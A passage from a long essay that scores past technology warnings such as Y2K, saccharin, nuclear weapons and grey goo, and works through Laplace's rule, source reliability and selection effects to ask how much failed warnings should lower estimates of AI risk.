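The other three cases involved saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease called southern corn leaf blight. Regulators required warning labels on saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, by a mechanism that turned out not to matter in humans. They also delayed food irradiation, which later reviews found safe for consumers. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected the blight to ruin the crop again. The blight returned but did much less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

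Hansen and Tickner don't think the officials who warned about saccharin were foolish. No one could have known in 1977 that the result would apply only to rats. A warning can be reasonable and still prove false, or come true by luck, so these verdicts don't measure how well the warner reasoned.

### Why 4 in 88 is not a false-alarm rate

The researchers sampled accusations that a warning was false, mostly from people who thought governments regulated too much, so the figure of about 5 percent can't be read as the share of all warnings that are false. Such a list would leave out warnings that everybody accepted and crank letters that no official read, and nobody knows how many of either there were.

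Requiring that regulators acted also excludes some of the clearest false alarms. A 1998 study of twelve children suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. Large studies found no such link, and ten of the original study's authors withdrew their support for its findings in 2004. By then many British parents had refused the vaccine. Because health agencies kept recommending it, MMR counts as an "unregulated alarm", not a false positive. That makes sense in a study of regulation, but anyone scoring warnings should call it a false alarm.

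The totals are sensitive to decisions like this. If all eleven unregulated alarms were baseless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 15. A strict scorer might also add the seven cases of "too narrow a definition", reasoning that a warning about one harm is still wrong if the product causes a different one, which would bring the total to 22. Leaving out the 32 undecided cases would then give a false-alarm rate of 22 in 56, or 39 percent. This figure comes from the same 88 cases as the 5 percent, but it is probably too high, because some of the unregulated alarms may have been about real hazards.

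Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might classify some cases differently. They also conclude that fear of false positives is misplaced, so they have a position to defend. They require high confidence that something is harmless, which puts many cases in their "the jury is still out" category. Even so, they set out their criteria and published the whole list, which is more than compilers of technology-panic lists have done.

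The result is most useful as a reason to check lists of supposed false alarms. When researchers looked up a large set of these cases one by one, nearly a third were real dangers. Lists of panics about technology may be more accurate, but we can't know that without checking the cases.

### How much did the Y2K repairs matter?

Early programmers saved expensive computer storage by writing years with two digits, so a machine might read the year 2000 as 1900. By the late 1990s many experts expected widespread failures on 1 January 2000, and a few writers expected the end of the world as we know it. Estimates of repair costs range from about $300 billion, in The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, to $500 billion. Very little went wrong on the day. The worst failures in Nextgov's *Y2K global glitch list complete* (2000) include minor problems at two Spanish nuclear reactors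 and some faulty credit card transactions.

The economist John Quiggin had doubted beforehand that the Y2K bug was a serious danger, and he thought most of the money spent on it was wasted. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he points to the countries that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K committee first met in February 1999, and its head estimated later that year that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was. Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem. A British body called Taskforce 2000 told travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year, but neither those countries nor Eastern Europe had serious trouble.

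This is strong evidence because people who believed in the danger had predicted what would happen in those countries. When a forecast suggested that Italy and Spain would be ready after all, an analyst quoted in Computerworld's *Report Y2K glitches likely impact limited* called the idea "ridiculous". Afterwards, Maggie Parent of the bank Morgan Stanley Dean Witter admitted in *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse* that her group had expected "some significant blowouts".

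People who defend the repairs have two explanations. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* gives one of them, that Russia and Eastern Europe depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things broke. Quiggin thinks this explanation is absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. He adds that countries with older machines should have had more trouble, since the bug was mainly in old code.

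The better explanation is that latecomers learned from everyone else. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, argues that the bug was real and that the repairs greatly reduced the harm. *Y2K successful practice for AI alignment* summarises his view as being that latecomers benefited from the work of those who had spent a fortune. John Koskinen, who ran the American programme, gave an example in an interview published by the Co-Intelligence Institute. Engineers found after about a year of testing that lifts did not have a problem, so a country that started late knew not to bother with them.

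Quiggin replies that, in that case, Australia could have saved its money by copying Italy. But somebody had to do the testing first, and Koskinen thought the big banks would never have finished if everyone had waited until 1999. Small firms may also have unknowingly benefited from buying software that the manufacturer had already fixed.

However, the lifts also count against the warning. In 1998 the House of Commons Library listed lifts, vehicles and fax machines as equipment that the bug might affect. If tests found that lifts were safe all along, the warning about lifts was a false alarm, regardless of who paid for the tests.

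Y2K needs at least two verdicts. The warning that old business software would mishandle dates was correct, and repairs averted some of the harm. The warning that society would collapse was a false alarm, because even countries that had repaired little did not come close to collapsing. The official International Y2K Cooperation Center deserves some credit for its forecast shortly before 2000. According to E-Commerce Times, it expected many errors but a moderate overall effect, partly because most infrastructure made only limited use of digital controls.

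Nobody knows how much harm the Y2K repairs prevented, because governments made little effort to find out. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, and the only official account was a 17-page report that did not compare costs with benefits.

### Bombers and nuclear weapons

The remark about the next war wiping out European civilisation, which Mueller connects with chemical weapons, seems to come from a parliamentary debate in 1932. The speaker, Stanley Baldwin, then between terms as prime minister, was talking about aircraft. Ben Landau-Taylor, who quotes the speech in Palladium, says Baldwin and his contemporaries correctly foresaw the bombing of cities but greatly overestimated its effects. By his figures, the Second World War killed about 7 percent of Europe's population, much the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century, and new weapons such as tanks and aircraft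 probably caused less than a tenth of the war's deaths. Baldwin's warning was partly fulfilled, since bombers killed a great many people but civilisation survived.

Nuclear warnings are harder to score, because some people predicted that a nuclear war would happen and others that such a war would destroy humanity. Hans Morgenthau made the first kind of prediction: he thought in 1979 that war was unavoidable. He gave no date, saying only that the international system could not survive "for long". Mueller says the system proved quite stable. It might be fairer to say that the Cold War order did collapse, about a decade later, and that Morgenthau's mistake was to think it could only end in war. His certainty looks unjustified, but the danger he described remains because several countries still have nuclear weapons.

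The nuclear danger can't be called averted either. *On AI Doom* credits the long diplomatic effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and notes that the world still came very close to war a couple of times. The close calls are evidence that the danger was real, and the treaties show that people acted. But nobody can observe what would have happened without the diplomacy, so nobody knows whether the treaties made the difference. "Unresolved" is the safest verdict, although each year without a nuclear war is some evidence that the risk in a typical year is low.

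The second prediction depends on a war that hasn't happened, but evidence can still weaken it. Landau-Taylor describes how the feared cause of extinction changed. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard popularised the idea of a cobalt bomb that would leave lethal fallout for years. Nobody built one, and fallout spreads too unevenly to cover the globe. In the 1980s people feared a nuclear winter instead, in which soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Smoke from the 1991 Gulf War oil fires did not rise as high as the models had predicted, but burning cities might behave differently, so this doesn't settle whether nuclear winter would happen. The claim that fallout would kill everyone looks like a false alarm, but Landau-Taylor accepts that a war could kill a hundred million people, which would still be a catastrophe.

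### Drexler, von Neumann and Ellul

The self-replicating machines that Eric Drexler warned about have never existed outside theory. In about 2005 the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology wrongly predicted that this kind of nanotechnology would arrive within ten years. But Drexler's warning was about what might happen if people built such machines, and they haven't.

The grey goo warning is unresolved, though it has become much less urgent. It would become a false alarm if chemists proved that the self-replicating machines were impossible. People who expected the technology soon should lose some credibility as judges of what engineers can build.

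John von Neumann wrote in 1955 that the world was in a crisis, but he declined to predict whether it would lead to war before 1980, saying it would be "presumptuous" to answer firmly. The world's survival therefore doesn't show that he was wrong, though sceptics might count it against him. He did make some predictions that we can check. He thought that by 1980 weapons would be so powerful that the globe would be "dangerously small" for them, and the superpowers' arsenals by then show that he was right. He also expected people to be able to control the climate within a few decades, which was wrong.

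Von Neumann's warning about the main danger has to be judged "unresolved". He thought the only safeguard was a long series of "small, correct decisions", according to a passage quoted in *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*. Perhaps politicians made those decisions, or perhaps the danger was smaller than he believed. The absence of war is consistent with both.

Jacques Ellul's warning is the hardest to score. He didn't say when efficient technique would end people's freedom or how to measure that freedom. Most of his book describes what he thought was already happening. He could also explain away disagreement, because his theory predicts that people will feel free while always choosing the efficient method.

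One possible test of Ellul's claim is whether societies ever turn down a powerful technology. Hansen and Tickner report that by late 1975 American utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned nuclear reactors and cancelled nine more, mainly because of cost. A follower of Ellul could answer that efficiency had decided the matter as usual, even though this looks like a society turning a technology down. If his followers can reconcile the claim with contrary evidence this easily, a verdict on it would mean little, and the claim should not count for or against anyone's track record.

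### The people who were right about the change

algon33 has more examples of mocked warnings that came true than the textile workers and coffee houses. The post says that books made people worse at reciting long poems from memory, and that television and the internet destroyed their ability to read complex works. It goes on to include warnings about easier divorce and the acceptance of homosexuality, on the grounds that the warners would see today's society as proof that they were right.

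People very plausibly memorise less when they can look things up. It is much less clear that the internet has destroyed anyone's ability to read difficult books, though the post seems to take this for granted.

Socrates may have been right that writing would change people's memories, but people who grew up with books don't mind the change, partly because books shaped what they care about. A scorer who asks only whether life got worse is therefore judging the change by the standards of the people it shaped. It seems best to score only whether the prediction was fulfilled or partly fulfilled, and to report separately by whose values the result is good or bad.

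This helps the warners in arguments about culture, but not with predictions of extinction. If such a prediction came true, nobody would be left to get used to the change, and if it failed, there would be no change to reinterpret.

### When "averted" and "unresolved" become excuses

A sceptic can reasonably object that this scheme is too lenient on people who issue warnings. If the disaster doesn't happen, they can say that they prevented it or that it is still coming.

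Landau-Taylor observes that the most careful warners speak only of possible scenarios, and so are "never publicly proven wrong". When one predicted mechanism of disaster fails, warners turn to another, as when nuclear winter replaced fallout, and after twenty or thirty years the audience loses interest without anyone admitting a mistake. Quiggin found the same problem in the incentives around Y2K. An official who recommended repairs risked very little, because if nothing went wrong, the official could credit the repairs. Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that "everyone claimed victory" on 1 January 2000. Some people who had predicted a collapse even suggested that it had happened and that the authorities were hiding it.

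Dropping the two verdicts would not solve this, because some harms really are averted. Landau-Taylor, for example, lists toxic pollution as an apocalypse that never arrived, but he also says that most wealthy countries required factories and landfills to clean up during the 1970s, and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The idea that pollution would leave the whole earth barren may always have been far-fetched. But if the cities are clean because governments forced industry to clean them, at least part of the warning was right.

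Both verdicts should require stronger evidence. Someone who claims that a harm was averted should be able to name the action that averted it and show that damage had already begun or tests had already failed. If only some places acted, the others should have fared worse. A warner who said beforehand that nothing could be done, as Morgenthau did, can't claim afterwards that action averted the harm. Quiggin also wants governments to evaluate preventive programmes once they are over, and to appoint official sceptics, like the devil's advocate who used to argue against candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church. Evaluations will be more convincing if they come from people who did not run the programme.

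If a warning is judged "unresolved", the warner should say what would settle the question. Hansen and Tickner, for example, were waiting for studies of people who had used mobile phones for more than ten years. The geneticists who paused recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 went further and changed their minds, agreeing within a year to resume under safety rules, as *On AI Doom* recounts. If a warner replaces one mechanism with another, the old one should get its own verdict, and the new one should start with no credit. An unresolved warning should count as neither a success nor a false alarm.

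The table applies these rules to the warnings discussed so far. It leaves out Ellul, whose thesis is too vague to score, and Heisenberg, who made no prediction. It also leaves out Norbert Wiener, whose warning about learning machines belongs with the record of AI warnings.

| Warning | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee houses and sedition | Partly fulfilled | Evidence that the plotting would have happened anyway |
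| Trains and madness | False alarm | Medical evidence that the motion of trains causes insanity |
| Edison on alternating current | Partly fulfilled | Evidence that direct current was just as deadly in ordinary use |
| Large Hadron Collider | False alarm | An error in the comparison with cosmic rays |
| Baldwin on bombers | Partly fulfilled | Very different figures for what bombing did |
| Y2K and business software | Averted, to an unknown extent | A study of organisations that made no repairs |
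| Y2K and the collapse of society | False alarm | Evidence that countries like Italy had secretly made large repairs |
| Morgenthau, Schell and Anders on nuclear weapons | Unresolved | A nuclear war, or complete disarmament |
| Speer on technology and war | Unresolved | Another war between great powers |
| Von Neumann on a finite earth | Unresolved | Good evidence of why the Cold War stayed cold |
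| Drexler on grey goo | Unresolved | Proof that the machines are impossible, or a working one |

The clear false alarms in this table are the warnings about trains, the collider and Y2K. None of them passed all the tests of similarity to AI. The four warnings that did came from Speer, von Neumann, Wiener and Drexler. Leaving Wiener's aside, the other three have not come true, but they are unresolved. The argument from past false alarms needs nearly all the earlier warnings to have been false, and nobody has shown that for the ones most like the warnings about AI.

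## Calculating how far failed warnings lower a probability

Suppose somebody compiled a list of twenty severe warnings from experts, each about a different technology. Every case is settled, and none of the predicted catastrophes happened. Nobody has compiled such a list, so the twenty warnings and all the percentages that follow from them are illustrative. The example also assumes for now that nobody picked these warnings because they failed, and that no two of them repeat the same mistake.

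A sceptic could work out how often warnings like these come true and apply that frequency to AI. Or the sceptic could treat a warning as testimony and ask how much weight it deserves given the record of the people who make such warnings. The two calculations rest on different assumptions and give different answers.

### How often do warnings come true?

None of the twenty warnings came true. Under Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, if s out of n cases came true, the probability for the next case is (s + 1)/(n + 2). This is better than the simplest estimate, the fraction that came true, which is zero here. Using that fraction, someone who tossed a coin twice and got two tails would conclude that it never lands heads.

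A line from 0 to 1 shows why. Someone marks a random point on it, and the distance from 0 to the mark represents the unknown share of warnings that come true. Each warning is another random point, and it comes true if it lands to the left of the mark. All twenty past warnings landed to the right. Together with the mark, they make 21 points, which divide the line into 22 gaps. The next point is equally likely to land in any gap, because all the points are placed at random and the newest is equally likely to have any position in the order. Only one gap is to the left of the mark, so the next warning has a 1/22 probability of coming true, or about 4.5 percent.

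Yudkowsky and Cotton-Barratt, in *Laplace's Rule of succession*, prove the rule with calculus. Call the unknown share p, and treat all its values as equally likely at the start. The probability of twenty failures is then (1 − p)^20, and the estimate for the next warning is the average of p, with each value weighted by how well it predicted those failures:

∫p(1 − p)^20 dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)^20 dp = 1/462 ÷ 1/21 = 1/22

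*The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) calls the assumption that all values are equally likely the rule's "Achilles's heel". The assumption implies that, before looking at any cases, one should give a warning of catastrophe a 50 percent chance of coming true. To show where treating ignorance as even odds leads, the economist John Maynard Keynes asked whether people who know no Arabic should think that every statement in Arabic is as likely to be true as false.

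The starting point is easy to change. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) note in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* that the rule amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real count. Someone who thinks catastrophes are rarer can instead add one success and nineteen failures (a Beta(1,19) distribution). This gives a starting probability of 1 in 20, or 5 percent, and twenty real failures reduce it to 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent.

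How firmly she believes in the 5 percent also matters. If it rests on the equivalent of 200 earlier cases, twenty failed warnings will barely lower it, but if it is little more than a hunch, they will lower it to almost zero.

| Starting assumption | Before the record | After twenty failures |
|---|---|---|
| All frequencies equally likely, Beta(1,1) | 50% | 4.5% |
| 5 percent, held firmly, Beta(10,190) | 5% | 4.5% |
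| 5 percent, held moderately, Beta(1,19) | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 percent, held loosely, Beta(0.05,0.95) | 5% | 0.24% |
| An even chance that such warnings never come true, otherwise all frequencies equally likely | 25% | 0.21% |

The assumption in the bottom row is the most favourable to a sceptic. Laplace's version gives zero probability to the claim that such warnings never come true, so no number of failures could raise it. Harold Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch pointed out in 1919 that this changes if the claim starts with some probability above zero. If it starts at 50 percent, twenty failures raise it to about 95 percent. But anyone who makes this assumption already thinks it quite likely that no technology can cause the kind of catastrophe experts warn about, and needs a reason for thinking so.

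The same record therefore supports an estimate of 4.5 percent or one about twenty times lower, and twenty cases are too few to show which is right. On the moderate assumption, a single failed warning, even the fairly drawn example that Scott Alexander imagined on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, would lower the probability only from 5 percent to 4.8 percent.

### Is the AI warning interchangeable with the others?

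The frequency calculation also assumes that the warnings are exchangeable, meaning that the probability of any pattern of outcomes depends only on how many warnings come true, not on which ones. Before learning any of the outcomes, a person would have to think it exactly as likely that the AI warning comes true and the train warning doesn't as the reverse.

Earlier writers had compared observing the world to drawing balls from an urn, and critics asked why the world should be like one. According to Zabell, the philosopher W. E. Johnson and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti made the comparison unnecessary. De Finetti showed that anyone who judges past and future cases to be exchangeable must, to be consistent, expect the future frequency to resemble the past one once there are enough cases. But the mathematics doesn't require that judgement, so someone who believes the warnings about AI can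 accept every step of the calculation and still deny that AI belongs in it. The four tests for inclusion were meant to find warnings at least roughly exchangeable with those about AI, and very few passed.

Laplace knew that his rule had limits. In his best-known example, he took history to be 5,000 years long, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to one. In his next sentence, which people who ridicule the example usually leave out, he added that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands what causes days and seasons. So 4.5 percent is a reasonable estimate for a person who knows only the tally of past warnings. Anyone who also knows something about how the technologies work should use that knowledge too.

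Laplace's rule gives different results depending on what is counted. In an example from Sevilla and Erdil, a region has had no earthquakes for ten years. The rule gives a 67 percent chance that the next decade will be quiet if a seismologist counts one quiet decade, but 52 percent if she counts ten quiet years. They propose a formula that doesn't depend on this choice. After T years without an event, the probability of none in the next t years is 1/(1 + t/T). If the twenty warnings covered eighty years in which no technology caused a catastrophe, the chance of one in the next ten years would be about 11 percent. This figure isn't comparable to the 4.5 percent, which applies to one warning and has no time limit. Sevilla and Erdil caution that both their formula and Laplace's overstate the chance of an event when there is good reason to expect it to be rare.

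A perfect record of failure is also weaker evidence about the long run than it seems. CSIS stresses that every panic before AI was mistaken. All twenty warnings in the example failed too, but Laplace's rule gives a probability of only 21/41, or about 51 percent, that the next twenty would all fail. On the Beta(1,19) assumption, the probability is 66 percent, which still leaves about a one in three chance that at least one comes true.

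A long list does help with Mueller's complaint about 10 percent forecasts. If the twenty experts had each said 10 percent, the chance that none of the twenty disasters would happen would be 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. That would be a fairly good reason to think the experts' numbers were too high. If they had each said 50 percent, the chance would be about one in a million.

### What is a warning worth?

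The testimony calculation starts with the share of new technologies that are dangerous, whether or not anyone warned about them. Suppose that 100 out of 2,000 new technologies are dangerous, a prior of 5 percent, and that experts warn about 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 30 percent of the safe ones. They then give 90 correct warnings and 570 false alarms, so about 13.6 percent of their warnings (90 out of 660) are correct. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 19 by the likelihood ratio of three (90 divided by 30) gives the same result, odds of 3 to 19.

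Most of these warnings are false alarms, but each one nearly triples the probability of danger. That warners are usually wrong is therefore not enough reason to ignore their warnings.

Now suppose the experts are much more nervous and warn about 85 percent of the safe technologies. They raise 1,615 false alarms, so only 90 of their 1,705 warnings, or about 5.3 percent, are right. A warning then barely raises the probability of danger above the original 5 percent. If the experts warned about safe and dangerous technologies equally often, a warning wouldn't change the probability at all.

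Unreliability alone can't push the probability any lower than that, because warnings would have to be more common when the technology is safe than when it is dangerous. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) compares two models of an unreliable source. In one, the source's claims are no more informative than a coin toss, so a sensible listener ignores them. In the other, a source can be "anti-reliable", like a used-car dealer whose praise for one car is a reason to buy a different one.

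Experts could conceivably be anti-reliable about technology, warning more often about safe technologies than dangerous ones. If they warned about 45 percent of the dangerous technologies and 90 percent of the safe ones, a warning would lower the probability of danger from 5 percent to about 2.6 percent. This might happen if governments kept the most dangerous projects secret while harmless technologies got all the attention. To show that experts are anti-reliable, a sceptic would need many cases of needless panic and many like tobacco and leaded petrol, where people worried too little. Sceptics usually offer only the panics, so some of Alexander's counterexamples would help them.

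We can't even work out from the twenty false alarms how often experts warn about safe technologies. If there were 25 safe technologies in the period, experts raised false alarms for 80 percent of them, but if there were 2,000, they did so for only 1 percent. We can't tell which is right from a list of past panics, because it leaves out the safe technologies that nobody warned about.

People also judge the source of a warning by how believable the warning sounds. Collins and colleagues gave participants claims attributed to a nurse or a drug addict, for example that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. Participants trusted a source less after an unexpected claim, and the source's reliability affected how much they believed the claim.

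A warning can reasonably make a listener more worried about a technology and less trusting of the person who gave the warning. Suppose she thinks the danger has a 5 percent chance of being real and the warner a 50 percent chance of being reliable, where a reliable warner always tells the truth and an unreliable one tosses a coin. After the warning, she should raise the probability of danger to 13.6 percent and lower the probability that the warner is reliable to 9 percent. She shouldn't then use the 9 percent figure to reassess the same warning, because the calculation has already counted the warning's implausibility against it.

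### The boy who cried wolf

In Aesop's fable *The Shepherd's Boy and the Wolf*, a boy amuses himself by shouting that a wolf is attacking the sheep. The villagers run to help and find nothing. He does it again, and when a wolf really comes, the villagers ignore him and the wolf kills sheep after sheep. The moral is that you can't believe a liar even when he tells the truth.

The false alarms of the boy who cried wolf showed that his warnings were worthless, but they weren't evidence of how many wolves lived in the forest. The villagers should have returned to what they believed about wolves before his first warning. Presumably they thought wolves were common enough to need a guard. Instead of replacing him with a more honest boy, they made the mistake of treating a worthless warning as a sign that the sheep were safe.

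In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the villagers learned a little about wolves by running up the hill and finding none, but they would have learned as much by going up without being called. Similarly, twenty technologies that proved safe are some evidence that technologies tend to be safe, regardless of what anyone said about them.

The record is also evidence about which description of the warners is more plausible. Twenty failures in a row would happen about 5 percent of the time if 13.6 percent of warnings were right, as with the more careful experts, and about 34 percent of the time if 5.3 percent were right, as with the nervous ones. The record therefore favours the nervous description by a factor of about six, assuming that 5 percent of technologies are dangerous. If the share is lower, the experts may be better at identifying dangerous technologies than the record suggests.

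### Why the two results must not be multiplied

The 4.5 percent from Laplace's rule is an estimate of how often a technology is dangerous when experts have warned about it, so it already includes the fact that experts are warning about AI. Treating it as a prior and adjusting it for those warnings, which gives 12.5 percent with a likelihood ratio of three, counts them twice.

Someone with the complete record of warnings about the 2,000 technologies would find that 90 of the 660 were right, or 13.6 percent. Multiplying those odds by three again would wrongly raise the probability to 32 percent.

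Sceptics can make the same mistake in the other direction. A sceptic might start from the 4.5 percent of warnings that come true, then halve the odds because the warners are hysterical, which gives a probability of about 2.3 percent. But if the warners are hysterical, that is already part of why so few of their warnings came true.

To avoid counting a warning twice, a person can start from the share of warnings that come true and add only evidence beyond the warning's existence, such as the results of experiments on AI systems. Or she can start from the share of all technologies that are dangerous and then adjust for the warning. Either starting point is legitimate for a combined estimate, as long as she doesn't mix the two.

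### Which sceptics need which calculation

The lists of failed predictions in CSIS and Palladium are arguments from frequency. They work only if the list is fair, the verdicts are correct, the starting assumption is defensible, and the past warnings are exchangeable with those about AI. If so, these arguments can lower the probability well below its starting value, which the testimony argument usually can't do.

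Mueller uses both arguments. His list of failed alarms is about frequency, and his claim that alarmists find a new threat whenever an old one subsides is about testimony. If they would sound the alarm whatever the facts, their alarm is not evidence either way, and the probability should stay at the prior. To argue for a probability below the prior, he would need to show that they are more likely to sound the alarm when the threat isn't real.

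Marc Andreessen also uses both in his essay, which his venture capital firm a16z published. On unemployment he argues from frequency, saying that people have feared for centuries that machines would take all the jobs, "and yet, it never happens". His two recent examples are the panics about outsourcing in the 2000s and automation in the 2010s. By Laplace's rule, those two failures alone would leave a 25 percent chance that the next such fear comes true, so he also needs the older cases, which have to be exchangeable with AI.

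He responds to warnings about the danger to humanity mostly by attacking the people who give them. He says some of them are paid to be afraid, and the ones who build AI are boasting about how important their work is. He quotes John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, that some people "confess guilt to claim credit for the sin".

Suppose Andreessen is right about all of them. In *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* (Young and de‐Wit, 2025), which models political claims, a completely biased source says the same thing whether or not it is true, so a listener who knows this should not change her mind at all. The model also implies that a claim is more persuasive when it goes against the speaker's bias. A warning from someone who makes money from AI should therefore count for more than one from someone paid to warn about it, unless Andreessen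 is right that the first is a boast.

His claim that every important technology has set off a moral panic has the same limit. He accepts that many of those technologies had bad outcomes. If they all caused panics, then panics are as common with dangerous technologies as with safe ones, and the panic about AI is not evidence that AI is safe. His case that AI is safe therefore has to depend on his separate argument that AI has no goals of its own.

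## Correcting for how the list was made

The calculation with twenty failed warnings assumed that nobody had picked those warnings because they failed. Real lists of past panics rarely meet this condition. They have selection effects, meaning that some kinds of case were more likely than others to be included. Some of these effects make people who warned about technology look worse than they were, and others make them look better.

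### The Pessimists Archive

At the Munk Debate, LeCun supported his examples by citing the Pessimists Archive, the website that Andreessen also relies on. The people who run it describe its subject as "the history of technophobia and moral panics", and they hope that looking at old fears will cure people of new ones. Its sponsors support it "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress". Recent issues of its newsletter cover the campaign against artificial ice, the fuss over the Walkman, and New York's ban on free legal advice by radio. In June 2026 its main writer, Louis Anslow, compared Mythos, an AI model that is good at hacking, to SATAN, a 1990s program that could find flaws in software and also caused a panic.

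Its admirers like the archive because the fears look silly now. In an endorsement that the Pessimists Archive displays, the AI researcher Andrew Ng praises it for documenting alarm over "many beneficial innovations", such as bicycles, lifts and radio. A columnist in the South African Daily Maverick found all the clippings "amusing in hindsight". Both descriptions depend on what happened after the newspapers went to press. (A warning can be amusing and still be right. The columnist's examples include cars, and road accidents now kill more than a million people a year.)

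Critics object that a collection like this makes the argument from past false alarms circular. If the archive includes only warnings about technologies that turned out to be safe, it can show only that people overestimated the dangers of safe technologies. It would leave out someone who warned in the 1930s that airships were too dangerous for passengers, because that warning was right. To apply the archive's lesson to AI, a sceptic must first assume that AI is one of the safe technologies, which is the point in dispute.

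Nobody can learn from the archive how rare dangerous technologies are, because it leaves them out. A sceptic therefore can't use it to argue that they are too rare for the omission to matter much. LeCun himself seems to think there are plenty. In his interview with The Hub, after describing the abandoned plans for nuclear-powered cars and rockets, he said there were "many examples" of promising technologies that people had not deployed for safety reasons. In his notes on Andreessen, Alan Jacobs asks for a list of technologies that had bad outcomes, to go with the list of inventions Andreessen approves of.

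### Two lists of twenty warnings

The stricter this selection is, the weaker the list is as evidence of how often warnings fail. Suppose a compiler accepts only failures and lists twenty of them. The compiler could fill that list whether 1 percent or 50 percent of all warnings come true. The list is equally probable either way, so its likelihood ratio is one, and it shouldn't change a reader's estimate of the failure rate. The 4.5 percent that Laplace's rule gives for twenty failures therefore doesn't apply. Scott Alexander made the same objection to the coffee example on Astral Codex Ten.

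Most lists are probably less strict. Suppose one contains 18 failures and 2 successes (warnings that came true), and its compilers were four times as likely to record a failure as a success. If, for example, they found 40 percent of the failures and 10 percent of the successes, the 18 failures represent 45 real ones and the 2 successes represent 20. The true success rate is then 20 in 65, or about 31 percent, instead of the list's 10 percent. A quicker way to get the same rate is to count each success four times, which gives 8 in 26.

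| How likely compilers were to record a failure, compared with a success | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|
| A quarter as likely | 2.7% |
| Equally likely | 10% |
| Twice as likely | 18% |
| Four times as likely | 31% |
| Ten times as likely | 53% |

Nobody has measured this ratio for any real list of technology panics. A researcher could estimate it by finding all the warnings in an independent source, such as a run of old newspapers, and checking what share of the failed warnings and what share of the successful ones are on the list.

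The correction also magnifies the effect of chance. If the list had contained three successes instead of two, the corrected rate would be 41 percent, and if it had contained one, 17 percent. For a list with no successes the correction does nothing, since four times zero is zero. A better approach is to calculate how likely such a list would be. If 30 percent of warnings came true, a fair list of twenty would have less than a one in a thousand chance of containing no successes. If the compilers were four times as likely to record failures, the chance would be about 13 percent. Even a moderate preference for failures therefore makes a list with no successes much weaker evidence that warnings rarely come true.

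### Forgotten prophets and famous ones

Other selection effects make people who give warnings look more reliable than they are. Most failed predictions of disaster are dull, and nobody keeps them. A little-read pamphlet predicting that a new kind of factory would ruin the country won't be in any archive today. People who turned out to be right are much easier to find, because others write books about them and thank them in public.

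Correcting for this lowers the success rate. If compilers were four times as likely to record a success as a failure, the list with 2 successes in 20 would imply a true rate of under 3 percent, as in the top row of the table. The two kinds of selection could cancel out, but they are very unlikely to do so exactly.

The failed warnings that people remember probably also differ from the ones they forget. Someone compiling a list to amuse readers will choose the panic about the Walkman rather than an engineer's sober forecast that did not come true. Lists of panics may be most likely to miss the severe expert warnings that most resemble those about AI, and some of these missed warnings were surely wrong.

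The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) has the opposite fault to the Pessimists Archive. By the agency's own account, most of the cases in this volume and its 2001 predecessor are "false negatives", in which there were early warnings but nobody acted to prevent the harm. The first volume used 14 case studies of hazards to health and the environment to examine whether people could have acted early enough to prevent harm. The second adds leaded petrol, the mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, and a pesticide that made many of the men who used it sterile.

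The book includes cases of this kind because the danger was real. They can help explain why people ignore good warnings, but they can't show how often warnings are good. The editors knew that the first volume had neglected false alarms, and they included Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the second to fill the gap. They also added some hazards that were still in dispute, such as mobile phones and nanotechnology, so the selection is less skewed than a list of only proven dangers would be.

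Combining the two collections would not correct for how each was made. Twenty clippings from the archive and twenty of the agency's proven dangers would give a success rate of 50 percent only because someone chose equal numbers from both.

### When a correct warning leaves no survivors

When Ng endorsed the archive, he wondered whether today's statements about AI and human extinction would appear there once the alarm had died down. They may well appear if they are wrong, but nobody would be alive to record that they were right.

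This is an observer selection effect. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that it leads people to underestimate the risk of catastrophes. The title refers to the part of possible history that nobody could look back on because it would have left no observers.

In their example, a gigantic volcanic eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in a million years, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Out of 100 such planets, 50 would have no eruption, and people would survive on only 5 of the other 50. That leaves 55 planets with anyone to study the geology, and 5 of those, or about 9 percent, have an eruption in their past. The true risk of 50 percent is 5.5 times as high. The gap grows as the eruptions become deadlier. For events that would certainly kill everyone, they conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability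 estimates".

Ćirković and colleagues were mainly interested in natural dangers such as asteroids and exploding stars, and thought people could learn little about most man-made ones from statistics about the distant past. But they criticised the argument that particle colliders must be safe because the earth has survived cosmic rays for billions of years. If a collision could make the vacuum of space collapse and destroy everything nearby, nobody could have found such an event in the earth's past. They accepted a different argument for safety, which Bostrom and Max Tegmark made in 2005. If such events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the earth formed fairly late. Bostrom and Tegmark calculated that the rate was less than one in a billion per year.

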